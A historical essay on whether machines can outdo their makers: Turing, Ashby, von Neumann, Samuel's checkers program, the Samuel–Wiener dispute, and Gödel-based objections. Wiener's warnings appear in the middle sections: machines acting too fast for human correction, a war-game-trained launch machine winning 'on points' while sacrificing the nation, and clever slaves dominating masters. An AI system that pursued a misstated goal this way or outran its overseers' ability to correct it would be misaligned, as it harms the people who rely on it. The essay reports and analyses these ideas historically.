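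Turing answered reason (e), that a machine's intelligence only reflects its creator's, by comparing the creator to a teacher. (The printed text mislabels this objection "d".) A teacher whose pupil makes discoveries would be pleased with his own methods, Turing wrote, but would not claim the discoveries unless he had told the pupil about them. The teacher would have expected the kind of work the pupil did, in very broad outline, without foreseeing the details. Turing thought that machines already produced this situation to a small degree, and gave the example of a "paper machine", a set of written rules for playing chess that a person carries out by hand. He reported that playing against one felt like pitting one's wits against something alive.

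The comparison shows that helping to cause a discovery is different from making it. It is less effective against the claim that the designer is the total cause, because a teacher does not design his pupil's brain, and the pupil also learns from books, other people and his own mistakes. A defender of the belief can say that this is why pupils surpass their teachers, and that a machine has no such advantages. To answer him, Turing needed to show that a machine can also learn from something other than its designer.

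### A random tape

In his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing suggested two such sources. One was a teacher who had not built the machine. A maker could fake a machine's education by arranging its experiences to produce a form he had planned in advance. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. To rule it out, he would have given the teaching to a skilled schoolmaster who did not know how the machine worked inside. The mechanic who had built the machine could keep it running, and if he suspected a fault he could set it back to an earlier position and ask for the lessons to be repeated, but he could not teach. Turing thought this separation of roles was needed only to check the mechanic's honesty, and he would not have bothered with it while the work was experimental.

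The other source was chance. Turing wanted each machine to consult a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s, in equal quantities, when making choices. Two machines with the same education could then develop differently. An experimenter could also steer a machine by overriding the tape. Turing estimated that if the experimenter forced a particular choice at ten places, about one unforced machine in 1,024 "or more" would develop as far as the steered one.

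The figure comes from multiplying the chances. If each of the ten choices has two options, an unforced machine has a 1 in 2 chance of taking the experimenter's option each time, and so a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of taking it all ten times. Turing warned that the estimate could not be exact, because "degree of development" is a subjective idea and the steered machine might also have been lucky in its other choices.

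Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, makes it possible to measure the experimenter's guidance in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An experimenter who forces ten choices gives the machine ten bits of guidance. Someone who didn't know how to guide it could build a few thousand machines, let random tapes determine their choices, and expect a few to be as good as the guided one. But he would still have to find them, and picking out one machine in 1,024 also takes ten bits. A random tape therefore provides the variety that Sayers thought machines lacked, but something else has to tell the good variations from the bad.

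### Ashby's chess player

Ashby answered that winning and losing could do it. He presented the idea in March 1952 at one of the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in New York where engineers, mathematicians, physiologists and social scientists discussed feedback and communication. The published transcript records the discussion. Two months later he put the question to readers of a philosophy journal in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (Ashby, 1952).

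Ashby let the machine look no more moves ahead than its designer could. Neither can follow the game to its end, so both have to judge the positions they reach, deciding for instance whether an exposed king matters more than an extra pawn. A machine that used the designer's rules for judging positions would judge no better than the designer, so he proposed taking the rules from a random source. The machine plays games with these rules, keeps the ones that win, and replaces the ones that lose with new random ones.

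If this works, it is because a win is much easier to recognise than to achieve. A beginner who knows the rules can tell when a king is in checkmate, even in a game between two masters whose moves he does not understand. The designer of Ashby's machine needs only that much knowledge. He never has to recognise a good rule for judging positions, so nothing in the process stops the machine's rules from becoming better than his own.

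According to *Intelligence Amplification*, a dictionary entry on Principia Cybernetica Web, a chess computer can be no better than its designer if he has specified all the "good" moves himself, but it will exceed him if it remembers its successes and failures, considers more alternatives and decides better and faster than he could. The belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker is close to the truth about the first kind of computer, although even that computer might beat the man whose moves it copies, because it never gets tired.

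Two engineers at the Macy conference objected to the random source. Julian Bigelow had worked on the computer that the mathematician John von Neumann was building in Princeton, and Jerome Wiesner came from MIT. They argued that randomness adds no information and that a machine searching the possible rules systematically would do just as well. If they were right, it was hard to see where the machine's extra skill could come from, since a random source contains no information about chess and the designer, by assumption, does not know enough.

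### Where the information comes from

Suppose that the machine can play any of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, strategies. Exactly one of them is better than the designer's, and he has no idea which, so he regards all of them as equally likely. Singling out one takes 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no answers that each halve the number of candidates reduce 2²⁰ to one. A game that ends in a win or a loss supplies at most one bit, and supplies a full bit only if both results were equally likely beforehand. So the machine has to play at least 20 games. (A draw adds a third result, which raises the limit to about 1.58 bits a game and lowers the minimum to 13 games.)

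The 20 bits must come from the games, because only the games' results depend on which strategy is good. They do not come from the designer, who by assumption did not know which strategy was best, or from the random source, whose numbers have no connection with chess. A systematic list would not supply them either, since a strategy's place on the list does not indicate how well it plays.

Bigelow and Wiesner were therefore right about randomness, but their point does not undermine Ashby's conclusion. Systematic search can be faster than random search. If the machine tries one strategy per game and only the best one wins, going down a list finds it after about 524,000 games on average. Picking at random, with no record of earlier failures, takes about 1,049,000. In his 1950 paper Turing nevertheless preferred random search for a learning machine, because he expected many satisfactory solutions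 and a systematic search might begin with a long stretch that contained none. Random search also needs no record of what the machine has tried. Turing pointed out that evolution works this way, and that keeping track of every combination of genes would hardly be possible there.

Both methods take far more than 20 games because a game that the machine is almost certain to lose provides almost no information. The first game provides about 0.00002 bits. In real chess the results are also unreliable, since a good strategy can lose through bad luck with an opponent, and a loss does not show which of several rules caused it. Ashby seems to have worried about this. An index to his private journals, ashby.info's *Chess*, lists a 1951 note that eliminating wrong moves "may eliminate too much". He filed it near notes on evolution as an "information amplifier".

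Where the bits come from depends on whom the machine plays. A strong opponent's replies expose weak rules, so the machine acquires some of his skill. Some later programs have surpassed the people whose games they learned from, so he need not remain the better player. If the machine plays a copy of itself instead, the results follow from the rules of chess and the machine's own program, just as the equation of 1966 followed from Lander and Parkin's program. But the designer had not worked out those results, so the 20 bits measure what he did not know.

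Ashby's journal article dealt with more than chess. Roger Conant, who edited a collection of Ashby's writings in 1981, wrote in his introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* that Ashby was asking whether a machine can show more design than its designer put into it. The argument from design for God's existence assumes that it cannot. According to Conant, Ashby concluded that it can if the designer arranges for it to use information from its own experience, and that its true designer is then the explicit designer together with the environment.

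This is consistent with Descartes's principle, since the total cause now includes the games, but the principle no longer limits what one man's machine can do. It is less clear how much of the result to credit to the designer. In another note, according to ashby.info, Ashby considers a designer who is only partly responsible for a machine, and holds that the designer's share has a definite size only if no variety is lost between the sources and the finished machine. When two different instructions would have led to the same machine, there may be no fact about how much each contributor supplied.

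The numbers do not show that a given set of strategies includes one better than the designer's, or that the machine would find it in a reasonable time. To show either, one needs a working machine, such as Samuel's checkers program.

### Amplifying selection

Four years later Ashby generalised the idea in "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), which addressed the causal argument directly. He imagined a critic who says of any device that its designer made it, that it can select only what he made it to select, and "so it can do no more than he can". Ashby called the argument plausible and thought it needed careful examination.

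He compared the critic to a medieval engineer who knew about levers, cogs and pulleys. The engineer could correctly say that a machine worked by a man never gives out more work than the man puts in, and might conclude that no machine could ever amplify a man's power. Yet a stoker shovelling coal keeps all the wheels of a factory turning. Energy is conserved throughout, but the stoker supplies only the energy to lift the coal, and the burning coal supplies the rest.

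Ashby wanted to do the same for intelligence, which he treated as the ability to select appropriately from a set of possibilities. Producing possibilities is easy. A child who doodles for long enough will eventually write cos²x + sin²x = 1. That equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50, specifying it takes about 73 binary digits. Ashby calculated that the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, spell it out more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child has no preference for this equation over cos²x + sin²x = 2. As he learns mathematics, he becomes more selective and writes fewer equations, because he stops writing the false ones.

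Ashby argued that a person can amplify a selection by selecting the thing that will do the selecting. A gardener who picks a sieve, for example, does not have to pick out each stone by hand. Or suppose a man needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection, but it determines a selection of 15.6 bits when his secretary finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, since 2^15.6 is about 50,000.

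As with the chess player, the extra bits have a source, in this case the directory. Looking up a telephone number takes hardly any intelligence, so a large selection need not be a clever one. Ashby said that he wanted only answers to problems and was not inquiring into the "real" nature of intelligence. That was a reasonable aim, but it means his amplifier supports a narrower conclusion than the title of his essay suggests. It shows that a machine can select well where its designer could not. Whether that makes the machine more intelligent depends on how hard the selection is. Ashby was also careless with the word "intelligence" when he suggested that a brain-worker with an amplifier as strong as a workman's machinery would have an IQ of a million. IQ is a measure of how a person compares with other people, so multiplying it by ten thousand has no clear meaning.

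Ashby had built a small machine, the homeostat, that worked on his principle. It consisted of four connected electrical boxes, each with a needle, and was meant to hold all four needles steady at the centre. A bystander could change the conditions or the connections in any way. If the needles then drifted, the machine kept switching to new settings, taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles were steady again. It had about 300,000 combinations of settings, and Ashby had not foreseen in detail which would work. He hoped that people could state the conditions they wanted for an economy, such as unemployment below 100,000 and every family's income above £500 a year, and that a much larger machine of the same type could find an organisation that met them.

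The obvious difficulty is time. Ashby imagined a chessboard with ten men on each side, each able to move to about six squares, and asked how long it would take to find the best next two moves. He counted 6¹⁰ possibilities for each turn, and so 6⁴⁰ for two moves by each side. A machine that tested a million a second would need nearly a billion billion years. He seems to have made a mistake, because 6¹⁰ is the number of ways in which all ten men could move at once. In chess only one man moves per turn, which gives about 60 possibilities a turn and about 13 million for four turns, which the same machine could test in 13 seconds. Still, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of turns, so searching much further ahead soon becomes impossible.

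Ashby's best answer to the difficulty was to select part by part. Suppose a solution has 1,000 components and each can take 100 values. Testing every combination would take 100^1,000 trials, which no conceivable machine could finish. A searcher who can find the right value for each component separately needs at most 100 × 1,000, or 100,000, trials, which take little more than a day at one a second. In the chess example, if each of the 2²⁰ strategies is a combination of 20 yes-or-no choices and the machine can test each choice independently, 20 perfectly reliable tests could determine them all.

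Only some problems break up like this. Ashby believed that social and economic systems often do, at least temporarily, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately. Chess breaks up badly, because moving a rook by one square can change the value of the whole position, so he thought chess, the usual test for a mechanical brain, might be misleading. He claimed only that his method was possible in principle, and that the exponential figure alone could not rule it out.

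### Von Neumann's threshold

In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann stated the causal principle for machines that build other machines. If machine A can build machine B, it seems that A must contain a complete description of B and the equipment to read it and carry it out. A would then always be more complicated than B, and each generation of machines would be simpler than the one before.

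Von Neumann thought this argument plausible, but it contradicts what living things do. Organisms produce others as complicated as themselves, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complicated. In his 1949 lectures at the University of Illinois, which appear in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, he said that someone thinking about machine tools finds it obvious that a maker must be more complicated than its product, while someone thinking about organisms finds the opposite obvious.

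To resolve the conflict, he designed on paper a machine that could reproduce itself. He took the method from Turing's universal machine, which can imitate even a machine twice its size and complexity if given a description of that machine.

Von Neumann imagined a container in which simple parts float about in unlimited numbers, among them rigid bars, switches, and "muscles" that contract. His machine has three components and a coded description, which works like a punched tape:

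- A builds any machine whose description it receives, using the parts around it.
- B copies descriptions.
- C controls the other two. It has B make two copies of the description, has A build the machine from one of them, attaches the other copy to the new machine, and cuts the new machine loose.

If the description covers A, B and C together, the machine builds another A, B and C with its own copy of the description, and so reproduces itself. Von Neumann avoided an endless regress, in which the description would have to include a description of itself, by having the machine use the description in two ways. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it.

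The same machine can build one with more components than it has. If the description covers A, B, C and another device D, a machine without D produces a machine with D. By itself this does not defeat the causal principle, since the description of D had to come from somewhere, and von Neumann conceded that the description of a machine is as complex as the machine. But a description can change by accident. A change in the part that describes A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce, whereas a change in the part that describes D gives the offspring a different device, which it passes on to its own offspring. If the devices that work better survive, the result is Ashby's procedure spread over generations, and again no designer has to know in advance what will work.

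Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical level of complication can make only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so, in a process that "can become explosive". He guessed that the critical level would be in the millions of parts, counting simple parts of a dozen or two kinds, but said that he had no good estimate. His conclusion resembles Turing's comparison of minds with atomic piles, except that Turing was writing about ideas multiplying in one mind and von Neumann about successive generations of machines.

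By "complication" von Neumann meant how involved a machine's purposive operations are, which is much closer to intelligence than a count of parts. He acknowledged that he could not define or measure it, and said that his claims would stay vague until somebody could. In a manuscript he began in 1952, he set out to show that a machine can build any machine of a suitable kind, including a copy of itself. He also asked whether machines could evolve from less efficient types to more efficient ones, and wrote that an answer would mean little until the question was formulated more clearly. A much later paper, *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, offers a proof that a threshold exists. It assigns each system a "generation rank" and shows that in most cases the rank falls from parent to offspring. But the rank measures a system's capacity to produce offspring, not its intelligence.

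Von Neumann showed that machine tools are too simple to be good evidence that a machine cannot be more intelligent than its maker, though he did not prove that it can be. A lathe is very simple, and it makes things simpler still. He guessed that makers with fewer than a few million parts can produce only things simpler than themselves. He also estimated that the human nervous system has about ten billion neurons, so if his guess is even roughly right, a human designer is well above that level.

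## Samuel's checkers program and his dispute with Wiener

Samuel's checkers program was the best evidence of the period that a program could outperform its author. In 1959 he reported that it could learn to play better than he did. A year later he argued in the journal Science that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. He was answering Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), who had used checkers programs like Samuel's to argue the opposite.

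### How the program played

No machine can play checkers by examining every possible game. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices every billionth of a second. His program, which ran on an IBM 704, instead looked a few moves ahead and estimated how good the resulting positions were.

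The estimate was a weighted sum:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as how many more pieces the machine has than its opponent, and each w is a weight for how much that feature matters. If a piece advantage has a weight of 10 and control of the centre a weight of 2, a position in which the machine is one piece ahead but two points behind in the centre scores 10 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = 6. Samuel counted a king as worth one and a half ordinary pieces. He also made the program favour exchanges when it was ahead and avoid them when it was behind.

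The program chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would make the reply that was worst for the program. Suppose one move allowed replies that scored +20 and −7 for the program, and another allowed replies that scored +3 and +7. The program valued the first move at −7 and the second at +3, so it played the second, even though the first could lead to the highest score. It worked backwards in this way from the furthest positions it had examined to the move it had to make.

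Samuel's program normally looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It looked further if a capture was pending, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces means little, but never more than 20 moves ahead. A move usually took about 30 seconds.

### How it learned

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions it had met, along with the scores it had worked out for them by looking ahead. If a later three-move search ended at a stored position, the stored score already took account of three further moves, so the program could score the current position as if it had looked six moves ahead.

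Early attempts at learning failed because the program had no way to measure which moves brought a win closer. Two kings nearly always beat one, so a program that has stored all such positions rates every move as winning and may shuffle its kings about forever. Samuel solved this by reducing a position's score slightly for each move between it and the current position. The program then chose quick wins and slow defeats.

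The other method, which he called generalization, changed the weights. At each turn the program compared its immediate score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead, which was usually more accurate. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the program had undervalued the position, so it gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that proved unhelpful with others.

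Samuel trained his checkers program by having two versions play each other, one that adjusted its weights during the game and one that kept them fixed. Whenever the adjusting version won, the other version copied its weights. After the adjusting version lost three times, its largest adjustable weight was set to zero, on the assumption that the adjustments had gone in the wrong direction.

Ashby's imagined chess player would have learned only from wins and losses. Samuel's program learned faster because it could correct itself at every move. It needed a reliable standard for these corrections, so Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage himself. He noted that if the sign of that weight were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, in which each side tries to lose its pieces, and would get better at it with practice.

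### How strong it was

Samuel tested the program against people, against itself and against records of expert games. For the expert games, the program chose a move, compared it with the expert's, and counted how many of the available moves it rated above and below the expert's. Samuel then calculated how closely its ratings agreed with the experts' choices. He avoided giving it standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play well, because he wanted to study learning, not just build a strong program.

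Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in only 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. At 30 seconds a move, that is roughly a thousand moves.

Samuel was not an expert player, so beating him was not a high standard. Later reports of his results against the program differ. In February 1964 Wiener told an interviewer, in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, that the machine had systematically defeated its inventor "until he learned a little more about checkers". That October Burck wrote in Fortune that the program now consistently beat Samuel. Both may be right, since Samuel kept improving the program, but neither article gives scores.

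The program's most famous win came in 1962, in a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM presented as one of the best in the country. Nealey said no human had given him such competition in an endgame since 1954. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team that built the later checkers program Chinook, doubted that Nealey was a master and thought he had lost a drawn position through his own mistake. In a 1963 rematch, Nealey won one game and drew five.

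Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that the program's play had greatly improved but that it was "still unable to outplay checker masters". The game against Nealey is therefore poor evidence that machines had caught up with the best human players. But the games against Samuel matter more to the belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker, because he wrote the program.

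### Wiener's warning

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) appeared in *Science* on 6 May 1960, adapted from a lecture given the previous December. Wiener began with the opinion, which he attributed to "the man in the street", that machines cannot be original because nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He wrote that people often took this to mean that a machine must always remain open to human correction, and so dismissed Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might come to control mankind. Wiener rejected the opinion entirely, writing that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

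Wiener's main example was checkers. He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of training, somewhat longer than Samuel had reported, the programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them. He saw originality in their tactics, which could be quite unforeseen, and in the detailed weights that guided their strategy. He also acknowledged that they could consider only a fixed list of factors, and that they were clumsy in the endgame because they mostly used the same strategy throughout the game.

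Wiener's argument about speed does not depend on machines being original, or even intelligent. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand everything a machine does. But this may take them much longer than the machine takes to act, so their criticism may come too late to prevent damage. If a factory's program maximises bottle output, unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

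Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. The historian Sungook Hong explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) why speed was an urgent question at the time. Bombers had given a president two or three hours before they passed the point of no return, but a decision to fire missiles had to be made within minutes, and nobody could recall them after launch.

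Wiener also compared machines to slaves. He wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. As an example, he said that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated less intelligent Roman masters.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel published his answer, which its title called a refutation, in Science on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He argued that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is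 an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

The two men's positions compare as follows:

| Question | Wiener | Samuel |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program beat its author? | Yes | Yes, and his own did |
| Can anything come out that people have not put in? | Yes, including new tactics and weights | No, except through a malfunction |
| Does a machine have purposes of its own? | His examples do not require it | No |
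| Can people always correct a machine in time? | No, because it may act too fast | Control improves as people understand more (his view in 1964) |

Samuel and Wiener did not disagree about whether a program could become more skilled than its author. Samuel had published the evidence that it could, and in the passage quoted he denied only that machines have a will. Most of Wiener's examples, such as the bottle factory that could ruin its owner, do not require a machine with a will. But his comparison with slaves suggests one, because a slave who dominates his master has purposes of his own. Samuel therefore had some reason to think that Wiener was attributing a will to machines.

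Samuel and Wiener directly disagreed about whether a machine can produce anything that people have not put into it. But even if Samuel was right that it cannot, it doesn't follow that people can keep control. The factory's owner put in an instruction to maximise output and got an enormous number of bottles. He lost his money because the instruction was a poor statement of what he wanted. This case is consistent with Samuel's principle, so the principle cannot show that Wiener's fear was unfounded. Wiener urged people to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

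### Weights that Samuel never chose

Samuel's own program is a good test of what "put in" can mean. In his 1959 paper, he describes the correct signs and relative weights of the features as "unknown and unspecified", meaning that he did not know how much each feature mattered, or even whether some of them helped or hurt the side that had them. He also let the program choose which 16 of 38 features to use, from more than 22 billion possible combinations. If "put in" means written down by the programmer, Samuel did not put in the weights, and his principle is false.

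Samuel could answer that he put in the rule that produced them. But that stretches "put in" to cover whatever follows from the instructions, as with Lovelace's objection, so the principle sets no limit on how well a program can play.

Samuel's principle holds up much better when applied to purposes. He fixed the sign of the piece advantage himself, and in his paper he called it "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". He gave the program this aim and a way of finding out how to achieve it. Everything the program learned about the other features served that aim, and no amount of practice would have led it to play give-away checkers instead. This fits his distinction between the programmer's intentions and the subsidiary ones that a machine derives from them.

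Samuel also supplied many of the features the program used to describe a position. He had tried scoring schemes that ignored the usual concepts of checkers, but none worked. The program could select from his features and weight them, but it could not create new ones.

Samuel later gave a different reason for not thinking the machine superior. According to Burck, he insisted that it beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it make in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a man years, not because it knew anything a man could not know. On this account, it beat him without outplaying him in Ashby's sense.

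Speed cannot be the whole explanation, however. The 704 was just as fast before the training as after it, yet Samuel claimed that the machine had to learn in order to play better than its programmer. Rote learning might account for some of the improvement without any better judgement, because it had the effect of a deeper search. But adjusting the weights changed how the program judged a position. It is uncertain whether its judgement became better than Samuel's. To find out, he would have had to play it while both examined the same number of positions, as Ashby's test requires. His paper's claim that the program could beat him does not rest on such a comparison.

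The choice Samuel offered, between magic and a mechanical human will, also leaves out his own program. The program calculated weights that nobody had chosen, and one can check the arithmetic and accept this without any opinion about magic or free will.

### In the press and afterwards

Hong treats Wiener's article as symbolizing the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines. The article fitted a popular fear, which Felicia Lamport mocked in a 1961 poem that begins "Thinking machines are outwitting their masters" and later puns on Wiener's name. Samuel continued to argue the opposing case, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

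In the 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener sounded much closer to Samuel than he had in his article. When the magazine asked whether machines would become smarter than people, Wiener replied that if man is not smarter than the machine, "it's just too bad", but that the result would be suicide and not murder. He thought the main danger was intellectual laziness. He said that computers could certainly learn, but that they were not learning more than people did and would not for a long time, if ever.

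He even said that a computer "is just as valuable as the man using it", which is close to the belief that a machine cannot exceed its maker, with the user in place of the programmer. But he was explaining why so many computers were badly used. He estimated that only 10 per cent were used intelligently, and said that many owners were trying to buy intelligence they lacked. He still warned that a machine could win a war "technically" and destroy everything if people gave it the wrong criterion for victory.

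Samuel explained his view at greater length in Fortune. He expected programs that would modify their own rules, program other machines and design more powerful ones, but insisted that people would first have to show them how. He said that teaching a machine to be intelligent required a "higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding," than duplicating the intelligence in question. His checkers program is a poor example of this, unless he meant an understanding of how to make a machine learn. He understood that well enough to write the program, but the program came to play checkers better than he understood the game.

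He admitted one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Even then, he argued, people would gain control over the machine as they came to understand it. This does not answer Wiener's point about speed, because understanding that comes too late gives no control. Burck reported a similar worry from two other writers, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that military computers would react before the people nominally in charge could decide. He called their warnings one-sided but thought they had a valid point, and added that military and computer experts were already studying the problem.

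Wiener died in March 1964, a few weeks after his interview appeared. Samuel returned to the dispute in 1981, when he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani some comments on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s. Samuel (1981) thought the paper was level-headed, but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". In another version of the comments, he accused those who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

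By then Samuel expected computers to take over many tasks that the younger Wiener had thought they could not do. He still agreed with one remark in the early paper, that the dangers of the machine were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Wiener's bottle factory example, eight years later, illustrated that kind of danger.

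## Turing's computability results read as a limit on machines

Samuel and Wiener disagreed about programs that people had already written. Other opponents of machine intelligence argued from mathematical logic, and their argument, if it works, covers every program that anyone could write. Turing listed it as reason (d) in 1948 and called it the mathematical objection in his 1950 paper. It relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 and on one that Turing proved in 1936.

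### What Turing proved in 1936

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a mechanical method that would decide whether any given statement in the standard language of formal logic is valid, meaning true whatever its terms refer to. Logicians call the problem of finding this method the Entscheidungsproblem, German for "decision problem". Hilbert expected someone to solve it because he believed mathematics contained no unsolvable problems.

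To prove that Hilbert's decision method could not exist, Turing had to define exactly what a method is, and he did so with his imaginary machines. According to Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013), he devised the universal machine for this proof and was not thinking about electronic computers at all. The paper that supplied the theory of the general-purpose computer was therefore also a proof that there are tasks no computer can do. The American logician Alonzo Church took a different route, and Cooper (2012) notes in *The Incomputable Alan Turing* that Church reached the same answer first.

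Turing's own proof concerned machines that print digits for ever. Textbooks now usually present the halting problem instead, which is to decide whether a program ever stops. A program that counts down from 10 to zero stops, but one that counts up from zero, looking for a number smaller than zero, runs for ever. Suppose someone claims to have written a program H that correctly reports, for any program and any input, whether the program would stop on that input. H cannot simply run the program and wait, because H would never give an answer if the program ran for ever.

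Turing's result implies that H cannot exist, and the modern proof goes like this:

1. Use H to build another program, D. The input to D is the text of a program. D asks H whether that program would stop if someone gave it its own text as input.
2. If H answers "it stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "it runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. D asks H whether D stops on that input.
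4. If H answers "it stops", D loops for ever, so H was wrong. If H answers "it runs for ever", D stops, so H was wrong again.

The same construction defeats any other program that someone puts forward as H.

No single program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops. But for any one program and input, some program does give the right answer. The answer is either "it stops" or "it runs for ever", and a trivial program that always prints the right one is correct in that case, though the difficulty is knowing which trivial program to use. Turing made the same point in 1950, when he wrote that one machine may give a satisfactory answer to a question that another cannot answer.

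Suppose instead that H never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. When D uses H to check whether D itself will halt, either answer would be wrong, so H gives none and D runs for ever. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows that D never halts, and so seems to have seen a truth that H cannot establish. The mathematical objection relies on cases like this one. But the reasoning works only if H never makes a mistake.

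### Gödel's theorem

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, stated so exactly that a machine could check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, states that for every system S of the relevant type, there is a sentence G such that, if S is consistent, G is true but S cannot prove it. The relevant systems are those that include enough arithmetic and whose axioms a machine could list.

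G is a statement about whole numbers, but Gödel used a numerical code to make it true exactly when S does not prove it. If S proved G, it could also prove that G has a proof, because S can check proofs. That amounts to proving that G is false, so S would be inconsistent. A consistent S therefore does not prove G, and so G is true.

The theorem holds only if S is consistent, because under the usual rules of logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, G included. Gödel also showed that if S is consistent, it cannot prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

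Turing thought his own result was more convenient than Gödel's for discussing machines, because applying Gödel's first requires describing logical systems in terms of machines and machines in terms of logical systems.

### From the theorems to the mind

To turn these theorems into an argument that a machine cannot equal its maker, one needs something like this:

1. For any machine that answers mathematical questions, there is a question that it cannot answer correctly.
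2. A person can see the answer to that question.
3. So no machine equals the human mind.
4. The machine's maker has a human mind, so no machine equals its maker.

The American logician Emil Post reached the third step before almost anyone else. *Emil Post* (Urquhart 2008) describes how he anticipated the results of Gödel, Church and Turing in 1920–21 but did not publish until others had reached the same results. In a 1941 account of this early work, Post concluded that a mathematician is much more than a clever being who does quickly what a machine could do eventually. His reason, which Cooper quotes, was that "once the machine is made we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Post was relying on his own discoveries, not Turing's, and by "we" he meant mathematicians, whether or not they had made the machine. His account was not published until 1965, so it could have had little influence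 on the public argument of the 1950s.

One later critic called the argument the "Rosenbloom fallacy" because he thought it might have first appeared in Paul Rosenbloom's 1950 textbook of mathematical logic. The label doesn't show that Rosenbloom argued from Turing's theorem or was thinking about machines and their makers.

Ernest Nagel and James Newman brought the argument to a much wider audience in their book *Gödel's Proof* (1958). Its last chapter, "Concluding Reflections", compared the fixed instructions built into a calculating machine with the fixed rules of a formal system. Nagel and Newman inferred that innumerable problems in elementary number theory are beyond such machines, no matter how ingenious or fast. They credited this conclusion to Gödel and compared the machines with "the human brain", not with the engineers who designed them.

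The best-known version is "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961), by the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas. He argued that a person can see that a given machine's Gödel sentence is true, although the machine cannot prove it, and concluded that minds cannot be explained as machines. Lucas discussed Turing as an opponent. In reply to Turing's comparison of minds with atomic piles, he accepted that a sufficiently complicated machine might have a mind of its own, but said that it would no longer be a machine in his sense. He also allowed that people might one day create new minds by building very complicated systems of valves and relays. His argument is therefore about what to call a machine, and does not limit what people can make.

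The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book he used Turing's result as well as Gödel's. He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by following a procedure they could know to be sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood. His argument, too, is about human mathematicians in general.

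A recent version of the argument relies mainly on Turing. In *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) argue that the idea of artificial intelligence surpassing humanity misrepresents what intelligence is. They define the "halting language", in effect the complete list of programs that stop, as an object that no mechanical procedure can produce. They write that no Turing machine can ever "know" that this object exists, whereas people can learn of it by reading Turing's paper, so people seem to hold a privileged position.

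Whether a machine can know that the halting problem is unsolvable depends on what "know" means. In 1984 Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore published a proof of the theorem that their theorem-proving program had checked step by step. A machine can therefore state and establish the theorem. If knowing it requires some further understanding, anyone who claims that machines cannot know it needs a reason to think they lack that understanding, and Turing's theorem does not provide one.

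### Machines that make mistakes

Turing's main reply was that the theorems apply only to machines that never make mistakes. He told the London Mathematical Society in February 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and added that several theorems showed almost exactly that. He took the theorems, usually read as evidence of a limit on machines, as a reason not to demand perfect reliability from them.

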